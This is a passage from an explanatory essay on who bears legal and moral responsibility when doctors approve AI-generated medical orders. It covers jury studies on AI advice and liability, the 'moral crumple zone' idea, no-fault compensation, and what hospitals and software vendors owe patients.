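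But with a 76% probability of A, about 24 in 100 such patients would have something else. If the treatment for A could kill some of those 24, a careful doctor might rule out their conditions first, even if she agreed that A was the most likely diagnosis.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examined how jurors might judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. In the study, 2,000 US adults each read one of four versions of the case and judged the doctor. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice.

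When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor less harshly if she accepted it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it and giving the standard one did not similarly protect her. This result gives doctors little legal reason to resist the software. It also suggests that doctors are safest from liability when they follow advice that matches ordinary practice, as most pre-filled orders do. However, an order that is standard for most patients can still be wrong for a particular patient.

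In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had participants read about a radiologist whom a patient had sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the approximate share of participants who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
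| Also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| Found the problem, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse after rejecting correct advice from the AI, while making the same mistake as the AI gave no clear protection compared with having no AI. The software also records its recommendations, so a patient's lawyer can show that the doctor overruled a correct one.

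These results could encourage doctors to accept advice they doubt. Suppose that accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice would harm the patient equally and be equally likely to lead to a lawsuit. On the brain-bleed figures, a doctor who cared only about blame would accept the advice until she thought it about 59% likely to be wrong (73 ÷ (73 + 50)). On the lung-cancer figures, the threshold would be about 55%. If jurors blamed both mistakes equally, it would be 50%.

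That is only a modest incentive to accept recommendations, and real juries may behave differently. The participants judged short written cases alone, while jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. Bernstein's cases involved missed findings rather than approval of harmful orders, so they are better evidence about ignoring a correct warning than about approving the wrong antibiotic.

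### Who should take the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame even if she had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where accounts of operator error drew attention away from the design of the controls.

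An approval step can leave a doctor answerable for a decision that others largely shaped. The vendor chooses what the software reads, a manager decides how long the queue is, and a committee sets the default. The doctor controls only the final approval, but her name is on the order. If the vendor can blame her for every mistake because she signed, it has less reason to fix the software, and the clinic has less reason to hire more staff.

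Supporters of physician approval can reply that patients need someone answerable. A named doctor owes the patient a duty, can explain what happened and can lose her licence. A patient who could complain only to a software company might find that no particular person had made the decision. Utah's medical licensing board opposed the state's pilot, writing that "there is a reason prescription refills require physician authorization", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*.

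The reply is a good reason to keep a named doctor, but not to hold her responsible for everything. A fair test is whether a careful doctor could have found the error with the same information and time. If the screen showed a kidney result of 24 and she had four minutes, the mistake is largely hers, but if she had ten seconds, whoever set up the queue is mostly responsible. If the software failed to read the allergy letter and gave no warning, the vendor should be responsible for that. In all three cases, the patient can still ask the doctor for an explanation.

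Courts may not divide the blame this clearly, and a patient may not know whom to sue. Holm and colleagues therefore favour no-fault compensation, in which a public scheme pays injured patients without requiring proof of negligence. New Zealand's scheme, which began in 1974, covers treatment injuries that aren't a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, so the woman given nitrofurantoin wouldn't have to prove that the doctor, the clinic or the vendor was at fault.

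The disadvantages of a no-fault scheme are cost and possibly weaker deterrence. In 2005, New Zealand dropped a requirement to show medical error, and its spending on medical injuries then rose. If nobody has to establish why the software failed, a clinic may also be slower to find out, so the scheme would need a separate investigation of serious errors.

### What hospitals and vendors owe

In England, according to Holm and colleagues, a patient who does have to sue could sue the hospital trust as well as the doctor, either as the doctor's employer or directly for failing to provide a safe system of care. A direct claim fits understaffing well, because a doctor's approval of the recommendations can't excuse a manager's decision to give her 180 of them a day.

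Measuring the catch rate creates its own legal risk. If a clinic finds that its doctors stop only 40% of planted errors and changes nothing, a patient's lawyer would want to see that result. Many US states limit the use of internal quality reviews in court, so a clinic should get legal advice on how to run the tests and store the results before it starts. Skipping the tests would be a poor way to avoid this risk, because real errors would still reach patients.

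In the US, a vendor's duties depend on whether its software is regulated as a medical device. If it is, the vendor has duties to the FDA, which can include getting clearance before sale and reporting serious malfunctions. If the software is exempt, the vendor avoids those duties but must give doctors a real chance to review the basis for the advice. In the EU, a new product-liability directive treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defect can claim against the maker without proving negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

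The clinic's contract with the vendor can shift some of these costs. A clinic should check for clauses that make it pay for claims caused by the software, or that say the doctor accepts full responsibility by approving an order. It should also ask for a list of the records the software can't read, notice before each new version, and access to logs showing what the doctor saw when she signed. Without those logs, she may not be able to prove that the kidney result wasn't on her screen.
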